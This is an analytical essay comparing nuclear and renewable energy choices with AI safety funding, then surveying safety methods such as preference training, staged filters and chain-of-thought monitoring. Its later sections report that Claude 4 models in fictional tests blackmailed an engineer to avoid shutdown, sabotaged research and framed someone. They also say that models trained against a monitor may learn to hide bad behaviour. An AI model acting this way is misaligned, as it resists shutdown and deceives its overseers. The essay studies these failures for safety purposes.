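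Rickover explained that the designer of a paper reactor has not yet had to deal with these problems. His own programme soon had such problems when its sodium-cooled submarine reactor developed leaks.

Rickover was not a neutral judge, since he was building one kind of reactor while others promoted alternatives. His memo is a good reason to distrust the estimated cost of an unbuilt design, but not a reason to think the design is worse than the ones in use. Light water reactors were also paper reactors once. A sceptical government can add a margin to every estimate, but it will not learn how large the margin should be until someone builds the reactor.

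### Ontario's familiar reactor

The BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, is about as familiar as a new design can be. It is a boiling water reactor, borrows from a larger design that the US regulator has already certified, and uses an existing licensed fuel. Ontario Power Generation, the utility building the first one at Darlington, announced in November 2026 that it would miss its target date of October 2030 and exceed its budget of C$7.7 billion.

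The utility attributes this to the manufacturer's continuing engineering work on a first-of-a-kind unit, the first built to a design at commercial scale. Such a unit bears costs that later ones avoid. According to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026), the unfinished engineering has affected both construction and suppliers. GE Vernova Hitachi replies that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks also played a part. Each company has an interest in its own explanation. The utility expects to largely finish reassessing the cost and schedule by mid-2027, so the size of the overrun is still unknown.

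Ontario plans four of these reactors for C$20.9 billion. That leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the last three, or 43% less than the first. At the learning rate Cowan cites for American light water builders, a 10% fall in cost with each doubling of the number built, the last three would cost only about 15% less than the first on average. The rest of the saving has to come from equipment that all four units share, which the first unit's budget covers, and from engineering done only once.

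If the manufacturer's engineering really is a one-off expense, the first unit's overrun is a poor guide to the cost of the fourth, but it is still good evidence of what a country pays to build a design first, even when engineers have known that type of reactor for seventy years. A new AI design within the current paradigm might also bring expensive surprises, but a software developer can usually test and revise a design far more cheaply than a utility can.

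### Permits without construction

American regulators have become faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, received a construction permit for a BWRX-300 at Clinch River in September 2026, six weeks before Ontario's announcement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had finished its review in 14 months, four fewer than planned.

But TVA has not set a date for starting construction and is still negotiating with partners over who will pay. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that TVA's interim president, Mike Skaggs, said local customers should not bear first-of-a-kind costs for a technology that benefits the whole world. That is a reasonable position for TVA or any other utility. But if every utility prefers to buy a later unit, someone else has to be persuaded or paid to buy the first.

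In November the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved four of X-energy's high-temperature gas reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, where they would supply electricity and steam. The reactors use coated fuel particles that retain fission products up to very high temperatures. The permit was the first for a reactor of this kind in nearly 60 years and, according to the NRC (2026), the third for any advanced reactor that year. Young (2026), in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, sees the permit as a source of hope for the industry, but notes that costs remain high and some projects are in trouble.

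The permit does not commit Dow to building the plant. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. If Dow goes ahead, the plant could start up in the early 2030s, but it will need a separate licence to operate. The American permits show that a regulator can review an unfamiliar design in about a year and a half. They provide no evidence about what the reactors will cost, and Ontario's reactor ran into trouble well after it was licensed.

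TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, has gone further with Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, where excavation has begun. Its lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September 2026 after the companies failed to agree terms for the next phase of construction, as Meadows (2026) reported in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*. Three weeks later, TerraPower had not named a replacement. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company intends to put the contract out to bid again. TerraPower said that work was continuing and that the plant would still enter service in 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

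China is ahead in high-temperature gas reactors. Its demonstration plant at Shidao Bay, where two small reactors drive one turbine, entered commercial operation in December 2023. Construction began in 2012, so the project took eleven years even in a country with a large and active nuclear industry. The plant shows that the design can supply a grid, which no American developer of an advanced reactor has yet shown for its own design.

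The American military is again willing to buy new reactor designs early. Antares, a California start-up, has raised $470 million after its first test reactor sustained a chain reaction at Idaho National Laboratory. It plans to have a version generating electricity in 2027 and to begin deliveries to the military in 2028. Amir (2026), in *This startup just raised nearly $500 million to build nuclear reactors*, describes the military as insensitive to price and bound by an executive order to have a reactor on a US base by 30 September 2028. A military buyer in a hurry could pay for the expensive first units of a new design, as happened with Rickover's submarines.

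### Electricity on demand

The usual way to compare power stations is by levelised cost, which is everything a plant costs over its lifetime divided by all the electricity it produces. This measure treats a kilowatt-hour at noon in June as equal in value to one on a windless January evening. That hardly matters while renewables are scarce, because almost any output from a new solar farm lets a gas plant burn less fuel. Once renewables are plentiful, additional panels mostly produce power when the grid already has enough.

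Giving Green, an American group that directs donations to climate charities, used this point to answer a critic of its nuclear grants. It agrees that wind and solar will deliver most of the decarbonisation, but argues that costs rise steeply over the last 10–20%, when the grid has to fill seasonal gaps without fossil fuels. It sees a need at that stage for firm power, meaning electricity available whenever people want it. It relies on three modelling studies, which suggest that a net-zero American grid would need 700–900 gigawatts of new firm low-carbon capacity. Giving Green concedes that these studies use old cost assumptions and could model energy efficiency more carefully.

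The Energy Transitions Commission has estimated what whole power systems might cost in 2050, including storage, grids and wasted surplus power. Its middle estimates for the UK, in 2024 dollars per megawatt-hour, are as follows.

| Electricity mix | Generation alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| All wind and solar | 51 | 136 |
| 20% firm, 80% wind and solar | 61 | 131 |
| 50% firm, 50% wind and solar | 72 | 135 |

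A grid with some firm power costs about the same overall as one without it. Its generation is more expensive, but it needs fewer spare wind farms and less very long-term storage. The $5 saving in the second row is not meaningful, since each total could be about $30 higher or lower. The commission claims only that costs are comparable when firm power has a limited share.

Even this tie depends on a forecast. The commission assumes that firm power in the UK will fall from $170 per megawatt-hour to $115 by 2050. If it stayed at $170, a 20% share would add roughly $11 to the cost of the mixed grid, bringing it to $142. But the commission also expects offshore wind to fall from $110 to $70, and if that did not happen, the cost of the grid with no firm power would probably rise more. Other modellers find that nuclear takes a large share mainly under assumptions of cheap construction, low financing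 risk or limits on renewables. When they use costs from recent projects, new nuclear plants contribute very little.

Batteries are also reducing the need for other sources of firm power. The commission expects combinations of wind, solar and storage to be available about 95% of the time, and to be the quickest and cheapest source of firm clean power in many countries. Something still has to cover the other 5%, about 18 days a year, but a reactor is an expensive way to do it because most of its costs are the same whether it runs for 18 days or all year.

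Costs also vary more between countries than between some technologies. The commission puts the current cost of firm power in India at $53 per megawatt-hour, less than a third of the British figure, and bases both figures on nuclear costs. A second climate funder, who joined Giving Green in replying to the same critic, argues that costs are high in the West largely because it lost its suppliers and skilled workers after it stopped building reactors. On this view, a lack of orders helps keep Western reactors expensive, which is the lock-in argument applied to nuclear power as a whole.

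That could be right, but it does not help a government with a deadline in the 2030s, because it would have to rebuild an industry before benefiting from lower costs. Advanced designs would not help much either. The commission expects large, standardised reactors of established types to dominate nuclear construction over the next decade. It thinks next-generation designs are unlikely to reduce costs much in the near term, although they may find niches, such as supplying heat to new factories.

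### Getting to zero

Some defenders of nuclear power accept that new reactors do badly on speed, but object on ethical grounds to judging an energy policy mainly by how quickly it cuts emissions. They argue that a country that takes the fastest route may end up with wind and solar farms backed by gas plants, whose owners, workers and customers will then resist closing them. The planet keeps warming until net emissions reach zero, so a system that cuts most emissions and then stalls would not stop the warming.

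A simple comparison shows how much this matters. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year. A fast plan cuts emissions steadily to 15 units over 15 years and then gets stuck there. A slow plan cuts them steadily to zero over 30 years. By year 30 the fast plan has emitted about 1,090 units and the slow plan 1,500. The fast plan's total stays lower until around year 58. The same defenders acknowledge that this counts against them, because carbon dioxide emitted early does harm for longer.

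The risk of getting stuck is therefore a weak reason to hold back wind farms, but a good reason to prepare a new technology for the last 15%. If the country on the fast plan wants to finish by year 30 and a new technology takes 12 years to deliver, it has to start by year 18, only three years after progress stops. If the first attempts might fail, it has to start earlier. Giving Green makes a similar case for investing before anyone knows which technology will succeed.

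That case supports a small investment in several technologies more clearly than a large one in reactors. Giving Green's own nuclear grants fell from 17.5% of a $570,000 portfolio in 2023 to 1.7% of one worth $18.15 million, though in dollars they roughly tripled, from about $100,000 to $310,000. Grants of that size pay for policy research and advocacy, not a first reactor. In Ontario, the first of four units takes up more than a third of the total budget, so keeping the nuclear option open by building reactors would take more than 2% of an energy budget.

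Giving Green also accuses its critic of applying the test unevenly. If uncertain costs count against nuclear power, they should also count against carbon capture and new forms of geothermal energy, which have less of a track record. The same objection applies to the Scottish Government, which rejects new reactors as uncompetitive but includes carbon capture in its own net zero plan. Giving Green describes carbon capture as still at an early stage of demonstration, whereas nuclear power already supplies about 9% of the world's electricity.

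## Whether support for one energy option reduces support for another

The argument from delay depends on *k*, the share of a reactor's money that would otherwise have gone to renewables. Economists call it crowding out when support for one option reduces the money, people or attention another receives. Researchers have tried to measure it by comparing countries' electricity supplies and by examining what companies choose to research.

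### Nuclear countries and renewable countries

In October 2020 Benjamin Sovacool, Andy Stirling and three colleagues published a comparison of national electricity systems in *Nature Energy*. The comparison tested three hypotheses, which Sovacool and Stirling set out in *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research*. The first was that countries with more nuclear power tend to have lower carbon emissions, and the second was the same claim about renewable power. The third, called crowding out, was that countries with more of one tend to have less of the other.

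The study covered two overlapping periods, 1990–2004 and 2000–2014. For each country, the team averaged the nuclear and renewable shares of electricity over the first ten years of a period and compared them with carbon dioxide emissions per person later in that period. They did this for 30 countries with nuclear power, and again for countries with renewable power, 117 in the first period and 123 in the second. They controlled only for GDP per person, because richer countries emit more.

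Sovacool and Stirling found a statistically significant link between renewables and lower emissions, but none for nuclear power. They also found that nuclear and renewable shares tended to move in opposite directions, as the crowding-out hypothesis predicts. They concluded that governments should prioritise renewables, because pursuing nuclear power risks "suppressing the uptake of renewable energy".

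### Why a missing effect is not a zero effect

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. A study's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant result when there is a real effect. Power grows with the number of countries studied, because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

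Suppose each extra percentage point of nuclear power cuts emissions by 50 kilograms per person, and a study of 30 countries estimates this effect with a standard error of 30 kilograms. About six times in ten, such a study will find no statistically significant effect, and a researcher who treats "not significant" as "zero" will wrongly conclude that nuclear power does not cut emissions. With 120 similar countries, the standard error halves to 15 kilograms, and the study will miss the effect less than one time in ten.

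Fell, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to “Differences in carbon emissions reduction”*, argued that this had happened. They reanalysed the same data, averaging over each whole period so that energy shares and emissions came from the same years. They then repeated the calculation without countries whose GDP was below $2,000 per person, because poor countries have low emissions and little nuclear power, which can hide a link between nuclear power and low emissions elsewhere. The table gives their estimates of how many kilograms per person lower emissions are for each extra percentage point of either source. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

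| Sample | Nuclear | Renewables |
|---|---|---|
| 30 nuclear countries, 1990–2004 | 37 | 72 |
| 23 of these, without the poorest | 72* | 68 |
| 30 nuclear countries, 2000–2014 | 46 | 67 |
| 25 of these, without the poorest | 64* | 64 |
| 117 renewable countries, 1990–2004 | 15 | 50* |
| 57 of these, without the poorest | 43* | 64* |

In the first row, neither nuclear power nor renewables pass the test. The margin of error on the nuclear figure runs from about 90 kilograms less per person to 17 kilograms more. That range includes both zero and the 50-kilogram reduction that counts as a clear success for renewables in the sample of 117. In the second and fourth rows, nuclear power passes and renewables do not, although their estimates are almost the same. Applying the original study's reasoning to those two rows would mean recommending reactors.

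Results that change when five or seven countries drop out are fragile, whichever side they support. Fell and colleagues also chose the $2,000 cut-off after the original results were known.

Sovacool and colleagues responded to a similar criticism of their original study by arguing that significance tests already account for unequal sample sizes. The tests do hold the rate of false alarms at 5% for a sample of any size, but missed effects are still more common in small samples. The team also argued that their conclusion depends on the link being weaker for nuclear power than for renewables, not on any particular threshold. To support that, they would need to show that the difference between the two is larger than chance would produce. In the first row of the table, the difference is 35 kilograms, less than the standard error of the renewables figure alone.

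### Comparing each country with itself

Countries differ in many ways besides income. A cold country with coal mines may emit more every year than a mild one with large rivers, whatever its energy policy. Fell and colleagues therefore used a second method, with annual data for each country from 1990 to 2014. Country fixed effects remove permanent differences between countries by comparing each country with its own average. Year fixed effects remove anything that affects all countries at once, such as a jump in world fuel prices. This let them test whether a country's emissions fell, relative to other countries, in the years when its nuclear share rose.

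For the nuclear countries, this gave 744 observations instead of 30. The coefficients were −0.779 for the nuclear share and −1.082 for the renewable share, both highly significant. Fell and colleagues describe the outcome in one place as emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity and heat, and in another as emissions per person. If the first description is right, a ten-percentage-point increase in the nuclear share was associated with a fall of about 0.08 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That is plausible, since a coal plant emits roughly one tonne per megawatt-hour.

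Fell and colleagues call the two coefficients similar, but the one for renewables is 39% larger, although the margins of error overlap. Their method also cannot control for unmeasured factors that change over time within a country, such as heavy industry closing in the decade when a reactor opens. They calculated that even such a factor three times as strong as GDP would not explain away the nuclear result. But GDP has no clear effect of its own in that calculation, so the comparison is a weak test.

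Even so, the evidence no longer supports the claim that nuclear power does not reduce emissions. *Nature Energy* published the reanalysis in January 2022 as *Nuclear power and renewable energy are both associated with national decarbonization*.

The reanalysis does not settle whether crowding out occurs, because its method sets the question aside. Each coefficient describes what happens when one share rises and the other stays the same, so that the extra electricity replaces fossil fuels. If every extra point of nuclear power also removed *k* points of renewables, the fall in emissions would be

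0.779 − 1.082*k*

This is positive as long as *k* is below 0.72. On these figures, nuclear power would still reduce emissions if it displaced half a point of renewables for every point it added, but not if it displaced a full point. Because *k* is a share of electricity, it leaves out any difference in cost. Fell and colleagues make the same point with Germany, where new renewables made up for closed reactors. That case does not show that renewables cannot cut emissions.

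### Shares that have to add up

The evidence for crowding out in the original study was that nuclear and renewable shares are negatively correlated. The mathematician Daniel Perez objected that shares of the same total tend to be negatively correlated anyway. If *N*, *R* and *F* are the nuclear, renewable and remaining (mostly fossil) shares of a country's electricity, then *N* + *R* + *F* = 1. Perez (2022), in *An attempt of reproduction of Sovacool et al.’s “Differences in carbon emissions reduction”*, showed that the covariance of *N* and *R*, which measures how far they move together, must equal

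½ (Var *F* − Var *N* − Var *R*)

where Var is the variance, or how widely a share differs between countries. In the first period the variances were 0.115 for the fossil share, 0.025 for nuclear and 0.122 for renewables, which gives −0.016. At least two of the three pairs of shares always have a negative covariance.

If every country divided its electricity among three sources at random, favouring none, the correlation between any two shares would be −0.5, even though no source was crowding out another. Among the nuclear countries, Perez found rank correlations between nuclear and renewable shares of −0.34 in the first period and −0.24 in the second. Random division is not an exact benchmark, because real nuclear shares vary much less than fossil shares, but correlations of this size are not evidence that nuclear power and renewables compete.

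Perez went too far in attributing the negative correlation solely to arithmetic and how the shares happen to be distributed. That distribution results from decisions about what to build, and crowding out could have influenced those decisions. The correlation would probably be negative with or without crowding out, so it is poor evidence for either view.

Hydropower causes a further problem. Perez pointed out that most renewable electricity in those years came from dams, which suit a centralised grid, as nuclear power does. The original authors had expected a conflict partly because wind and solar suit a decentralised grid. Geography is a simpler explanation, since countries with mountains and large rivers could build dams and had less need of reactors.

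*A dialogue on examining datasets in the nuclear vs renewable energy debate* (Sovacool, Stirling and Perez, 2021) contains both the team's reply and Perez's answer. The team said that the role of hydropower was a fact about the period, not a flaw in their study, and that they had looked for correlations and never claimed to build a causal model. In response, Perez quoted their conclusion that countries planning large nuclear investments "are risking suppression of greater climate benefits" from renewables. That conclusion is a causal claim, as is any advice to choose one technology because the other would suppress it.

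The team has better arguments for crowding out than its correlations. In replies to readers, it noted that investment funds are limited, that splitting them reduces economies of scale, that each technology needs its own regulators, and that a grid designed around one suits the other less well. These are good reasons to expect some conflict, but *k* could still be 0.1 or 0.9.

Friedrich Wagner repeated the analysis in 2021 with data on 26 European countries and two worldwide databases. According to Perez's summary, Wagner detected no crowding out. In the European data, the nuclear and renewable shares were still negatively correlated, but not significantly. With only 26 countries, this result does not prove that there is no effect, just as the original nuclear result did not.

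### Does energy research displace other research?

The choice AI funders face is more like setting research budgets than building power stations. The economists David Popp and Richard Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From*, asked whether companies that do more energy research do less of something else. They first looked at 16 American industries, using data from 1983 to 1997 and, for seven of them, from as early as 1973. When total energy research rose, industries that did little of it did not cut their own research. For industries that did a lot, such as oil refining, the results were too imprecise to show whether they did.

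Popp and Newell then studied individual companies, using patents as a stand-in for research spending. Their main sample was 31 companies working on alternative energy, including wind, solar, fuel cells and liquid fuel made from coal. For each additional energy patent, a company filed about one fewer patent of another kind. That would be complete crowding out, but the estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation. They found no significant effect among 13 companies working on cleaner cars, although that sample was small.

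The companies in Popp and Newell's sample also held only 11% of alternative energy patents. The sample excludes specialist companies, which have no other research to cut, and very diversified ones such as General Electric.

The kind of research these companies gave up matters as much as the amount. Popp and Newell sorted the patents of 12 oil refiners into seven groups. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of the patents, refining made up a smaller one, with a correlation of −0.70. Some negative correlation is expected because the shares must add up to 100%, but a random division among seven groups would produce only about −0.17. The companies were therefore most likely to give up research that would have helped produce more fossil fuel. A climate funder would welcome that, and it is not evidence that one low-carbon technology displaces another.

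In a 2009 draft, Popp and Newell thought that companies might be short of money, because those with higher sales also filed more patents. By the published version (2012), they had concluded that companies were moving their effort to whatever had become more profitable. This matters for estimating *k*, because a company with a fixed budget has to take money from another project to match a grant, whereas if a company is following profits, support for one technology need not take anything from another that is still worth pursuing.

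A shortage of researchers could still limit the total amount of research. In a summary of the work for general readers, Popp cites evidence that when government research funding rises, some of the extra money goes to higher pay for existing scientists, because training new ones takes time. Popp recommends steady, gradual increases over surges. A surge of money for AI safety would presumably also go partly to higher pay.

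### When wind competes with solar

In *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies*, Baum, Lööf and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether support for one low-carbon option harms another. They examined about 7,000 patents from 2,100 companies alongside energy policy in 12 European countries to see whether support for wind power or fossil fuels was associated with fewer solar patents the following year.

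Baum and colleagues conclude that such effects are limited or non-existent overall, but their detailed results are less uniform. Public investment in wind installations was associated with fewer solar patents, as were guaranteed prices for wind power in their preferred model. Research subsidies for fossil fuels were also associated with fewer solar patents, while research subsidies for wind were associated with more. This may mean that technologies compete for customers but benefit from each other's research. Baum and colleagues warn that these associations are not proven effects, because unmeasured changes in industrial policy could influence both subsidies and patents.

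### How buying solar panels affected research on new ones

Support can also favour one version of a technology over another. In Germany, spending to get clean energy installed was about 40 times direct public spending on research. Most of the money from a guaranteed price for solar electricity goes to the type of solar cell that factories can already make in large numbers, even if the rules treat all types equally.

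*The Two Faces of Market Support* (Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues, 2013) studied how market support affected solar manufacturers, using interviews with 24 managers at nine companies in Europe, the United States, China and Japan, and with 16 industry experts. It distinguished exploration (research into new products) from exploitation (making and selling existing ones). Growing markets gave companies more money for exploration, but they also gave companies with mature technologies a strong reason to focus on building larger factories, which could cut their costs quickly. Companies working on less mature cells could not benefit from this as much, so market growth may have made it harder for them to enter the market.

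Suppose a company spends 10 million euros on research and 40 million on factories. After a subsidy-driven boom, it spends 20 million on research and 180 million on factories. The boom has not crowded out research in absolute terms, since the research budget has doubled, but research has fallen from 20% of the company's spending to 10%. The existing product has also become much cheaper, and a new type of cell has to match the lower price. As in Arthur's model, the leading technology benefits from increasing returns, and the subsidy adds to this advantage even if the government never intended to favour that technology.

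Interviews can show how managers reason, but not how much research would have happened without the subsidies. Solar research might have shifted towards manufacturing anyway. In *Technology Life Cycles in the Energy Sector*, Huenteler and colleagues traced patents from 1963 to 2009 and found that early inventions in solar products gave way to a surge of inventions in cell manufacturing, which they describe as the usual pattern for mass-produced goods. Hoppmann and colleagues present their conclusions as propositions for others to test.

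### What a convincing test would need

None of these studies isolates a change in support for one option that was independent of demand for the other. Without such a change, comparing the two budgets can't show whether support for one reduced support for the other. An oil crisis can lead a government to fund both reactors and solar panels, so the two budgets rise together even if each takes money from the other. A government that likes reactors and dislikes wind farms will raise the reactor budget and cut the wind budget, even if neither budget affects the other.

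Growth in electricity demand could also mislead researchers. Matthew Lockwood, commenting on Sovacool and Stirling's account, noted that governments have often chosen nuclear power when demand was rising and promoted renewables when it was flat. When demand is rising, a new power station is less likely to replace a coal plant because the country needs both.

A better test would use a change in support for one option caused by an accident of law or administration. For example, a court might strike down nuclear research funding in some regions on a technicality that has nothing to do with renewables. If nuclear budgets then fell by £100 million more in those regions than elsewhere, and renewable budgets rose by £30 million more, *k* would be 0.3. The researchers would have to measure pounds or megawatt-hours rather than shares, because a fall in one option's share automatically raises the combined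 share of the others. They would also need enough regions to detect an effect of that size, and enough years for budgets to adjust.

Real events rarely isolate the effect of support for one energy option on support for another. New drilling methods, not a change in interest in solar power, made gas cheap during the American shale boom. But cheap gas also lowers the price that a solar farm can charge for electricity. A fall in solar research after the boom could therefore reflect smaller expected profits, even if gas and solar did not compete for money or staff.

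ARIA's decision to stop funding specialised AI systems would not work as a test either, because the progress in mainstream models that prompted the decision could also attract money to mainstream safety research. If such funding rose after November 2025, that would not show that the cancelled programme had been holding it back.

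## How well the safety techniques now in use work

Progress in mainstream models changed ARIA's plans, but it made those models more capable, not necessarily safer. Money spent on new architectures delays safe AI only if the work it displaces would have succeeded. The premise that existing options work well enough therefore matters as much for AI as for wind farms, and it is harder to check for AI.

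### How developers train a model to behave

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. At this stage it can continue a threat as fluently as a recipe, so they train it further.

In training on human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request and pick the best. A second network, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the main model so that answers the preference model scores highly become more likely. The method is practical because the preference model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, but it also reproduces the raters' mistakes. If raters tend to prefer a confident answer to an accurate one, the main model will learn to sound confident.

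Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describe the problem of "scalable oversight". As models improve, people find it harder to judge answers that they do not fully understand, and collecting enough judgements becomes slow and expensive. One response is AI feedback, in which another model scores the answers against written rules. In one version, constitutional AI, people write these rules in a fixed document.

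AI feedback is cheaper, but the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it judges. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) seem to have met this problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they report poor results from using a preference model to select good examples of an AI system facing an ethical dilemma. They believe that neither the preference model nor Claude was reliable at judging how to act in such situations.

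Developers can also use a statement of values as training material. Anthropic trains Claude on documents that discuss its constitution, written like ordinary articles, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The reasoning is that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines.

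### Checks around the model

Other techniques are designed for cases where training fails. Filters, for example, are separate programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, proposes arranging them in stages, where a filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more capable filter that uses more.

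Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A first filter, which uses little compute, catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so it sends 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones to a second filter. The second filter uses more compute but has to process only 1% of the traffic. It catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Together the filters stop 94 of the 100 harmful requests and block about 100 harmless ones. These figures hold as long as real misuse resembles the examples on which the developer tested the filters.

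Developers also evaluate a model before release by giving it tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers. They decide in advance which score would require stronger protection. Specialist teams then try to defeat the protections. If a model scores low enough, the developer can argue that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues considered this argument appropriate for the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying. The argument resembles the proof that Weinberg described for reactor containment, which was sound for small reactors but failed for large ones.

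The last technique is to monitor the chain of thought, the working that recent models write out before they answer. The monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text for signs that the system is planning something its developer would not want. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. A plan may be obvious in the working before any single action looks suspicious.

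Shah and colleagues warn that if a developer trains a model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

### The case for working on today's kind of AI

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, made an early argument for concentrating on systems built with known methods. In 2016 Christiano estimated a more than 10% chance that such methods would produce human-level AI without any new insight into how intelligence works. Christiano argued that this chance justified making the alignment of such systems the largest focus of alignment research.

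Part of the argument is that researchers can start before they know the details. If four designs are equally likely and each would need a completely different safety method, researchers who don't know which design is right would waste three-quarters of their effort. Knowing in advance would therefore make them at most four times as efficient. The loss is real, but it doesn't justify waiting until the design is known.

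Christiano also thought that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the early scenario accounts for about 70% of the work's expected value (a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late one). Known methods are also most likely to be the ones that matter in the early scenario, since there would be less time for new ideas.

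Some researchers believed that nobody could make such systems safe. Christiano replied that strong evidence for this would be extremely valuable, and that AI researchers would probably need it before they seriously considered building AI another way. On this view, research on current systems could provide evidence for switching to a different architecture.

Much of this argument is stronger now, because the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers improved largely with more data and computation. But Christiano also wrote that no alignment method was ready to use at the time. The argument supports research on making today's kind of AI safe, including research on methods that no developer has adopted, but it does not show that the methods already in use are good enough.

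Google DeepMind's plan is based on a similar argument. Shah and colleagues thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they wanted an "anytime" approach, made up of measures a developer could quickly add to its current process whenever they became necessary. They accepted that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but doubted these would be ready in time. People who make the energy argument likewise favour what can be built before a deadline, but Shah and colleagues' deadline is a guess.

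### What DeepMind assumes about rivals

The plan assumes that the current paradigm will continue. Shah and colleagues considered two ways this could be wrong. If progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they will have to rethink the whole approach.

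They gave three reasons to think that a replacement is unlikely soon:

- The current paradigm has a large lead in money and expertise. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, which multiplies to a factor of roughly 270 million. The equipment and the workforce suit today's methods and would be less useful for others.
- As long as current methods keep improving, companies have little incentive to pay for slower and riskier research that might make their existing investments worthless. Shah and colleagues acknowledged a force in the other direction, since rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive.
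- They knew of no rival, mature or new, that came close to competing.

Only the last reason is about how good the rivals are. The other two would apply even to a rival with greater potential, just as buyers in Arthur's model keep choosing the leader after it has pulled ahead. Those two reasons are good grounds for predicting which systems companies will build, and therefore for preparing to make those systems safe, but they are weak evidence that no better system is possible.

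DeepMind also defines the current paradigm very broadly, as anything that relies on scaling up computation and data, on learning and search, and on algorithms that make these more efficient. Its examples of a real departure are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of the human brain. State-space models would fall within the current paradigm, and a system that never stops learning probably would too.

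In DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues set aside the possibility that a model could learn so much while in use that its behaviour changed drastically and its safety training stopped working. They thought this might require a significant change of architecture. A design could therefore fall within DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm and still undermine the safety techniques developed for it.

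The plan describes the focus on current systems as appropriate for a leading developer's main safety effort, and does not recommend that other funders copy DeepMind. It also recommends investing in slower research that might provide more safety, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI. Companies already had strong reasons to work on the techniques used in their products. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 31 as improving human feedback, which also makes products more useful, and two as "safety by design", meaning new ways to build systems that are safe from the start. The count leaves out unpublished work, but a public funder who backed human feedback might still have been paying for research that companies would have done anyway.

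### Training that carries over

The most detailed recent evidence on safety training comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to fix a fault Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it had largely left out situations like those in the tests, where the models could act by themselves, for instance by sending emails.

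The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the original model before publishing the scenarios, so its training data could not have included them.

| Extra training | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
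| Similar scenarios in which an AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which an AI also reasons about its values | 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Conversations giving people ethical advice | 3 | 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model still misbehaved two-thirds as often as before, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better.

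The last row shows the most encouraging result. In those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training is quite unlike the test. It still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers used in training mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

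In another experiment, training on the documents about the constitution and the stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. To check whether later training would undo the benefit, the team trained a small Claude model further with reinforcement learning, and the improvement persisted.

### Training that does not carry over

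Training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the broader assessment. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

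By the end of the year, Anthropic's view of its training in general was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over much better than other training, on a few kinds of test and mostly with older, smaller models. They did not show that good training carries over everywhere, and they said they had no systematic evidence about how their methods work as models grow.

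In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Claude worked without supervision to fix ten categories of bad behaviour in other models, such as violating people's privacy. It found a fix for all ten, as measured by public benchmarks, without making the models less capable. So improving a model's score on a known fault may soon take little effort.

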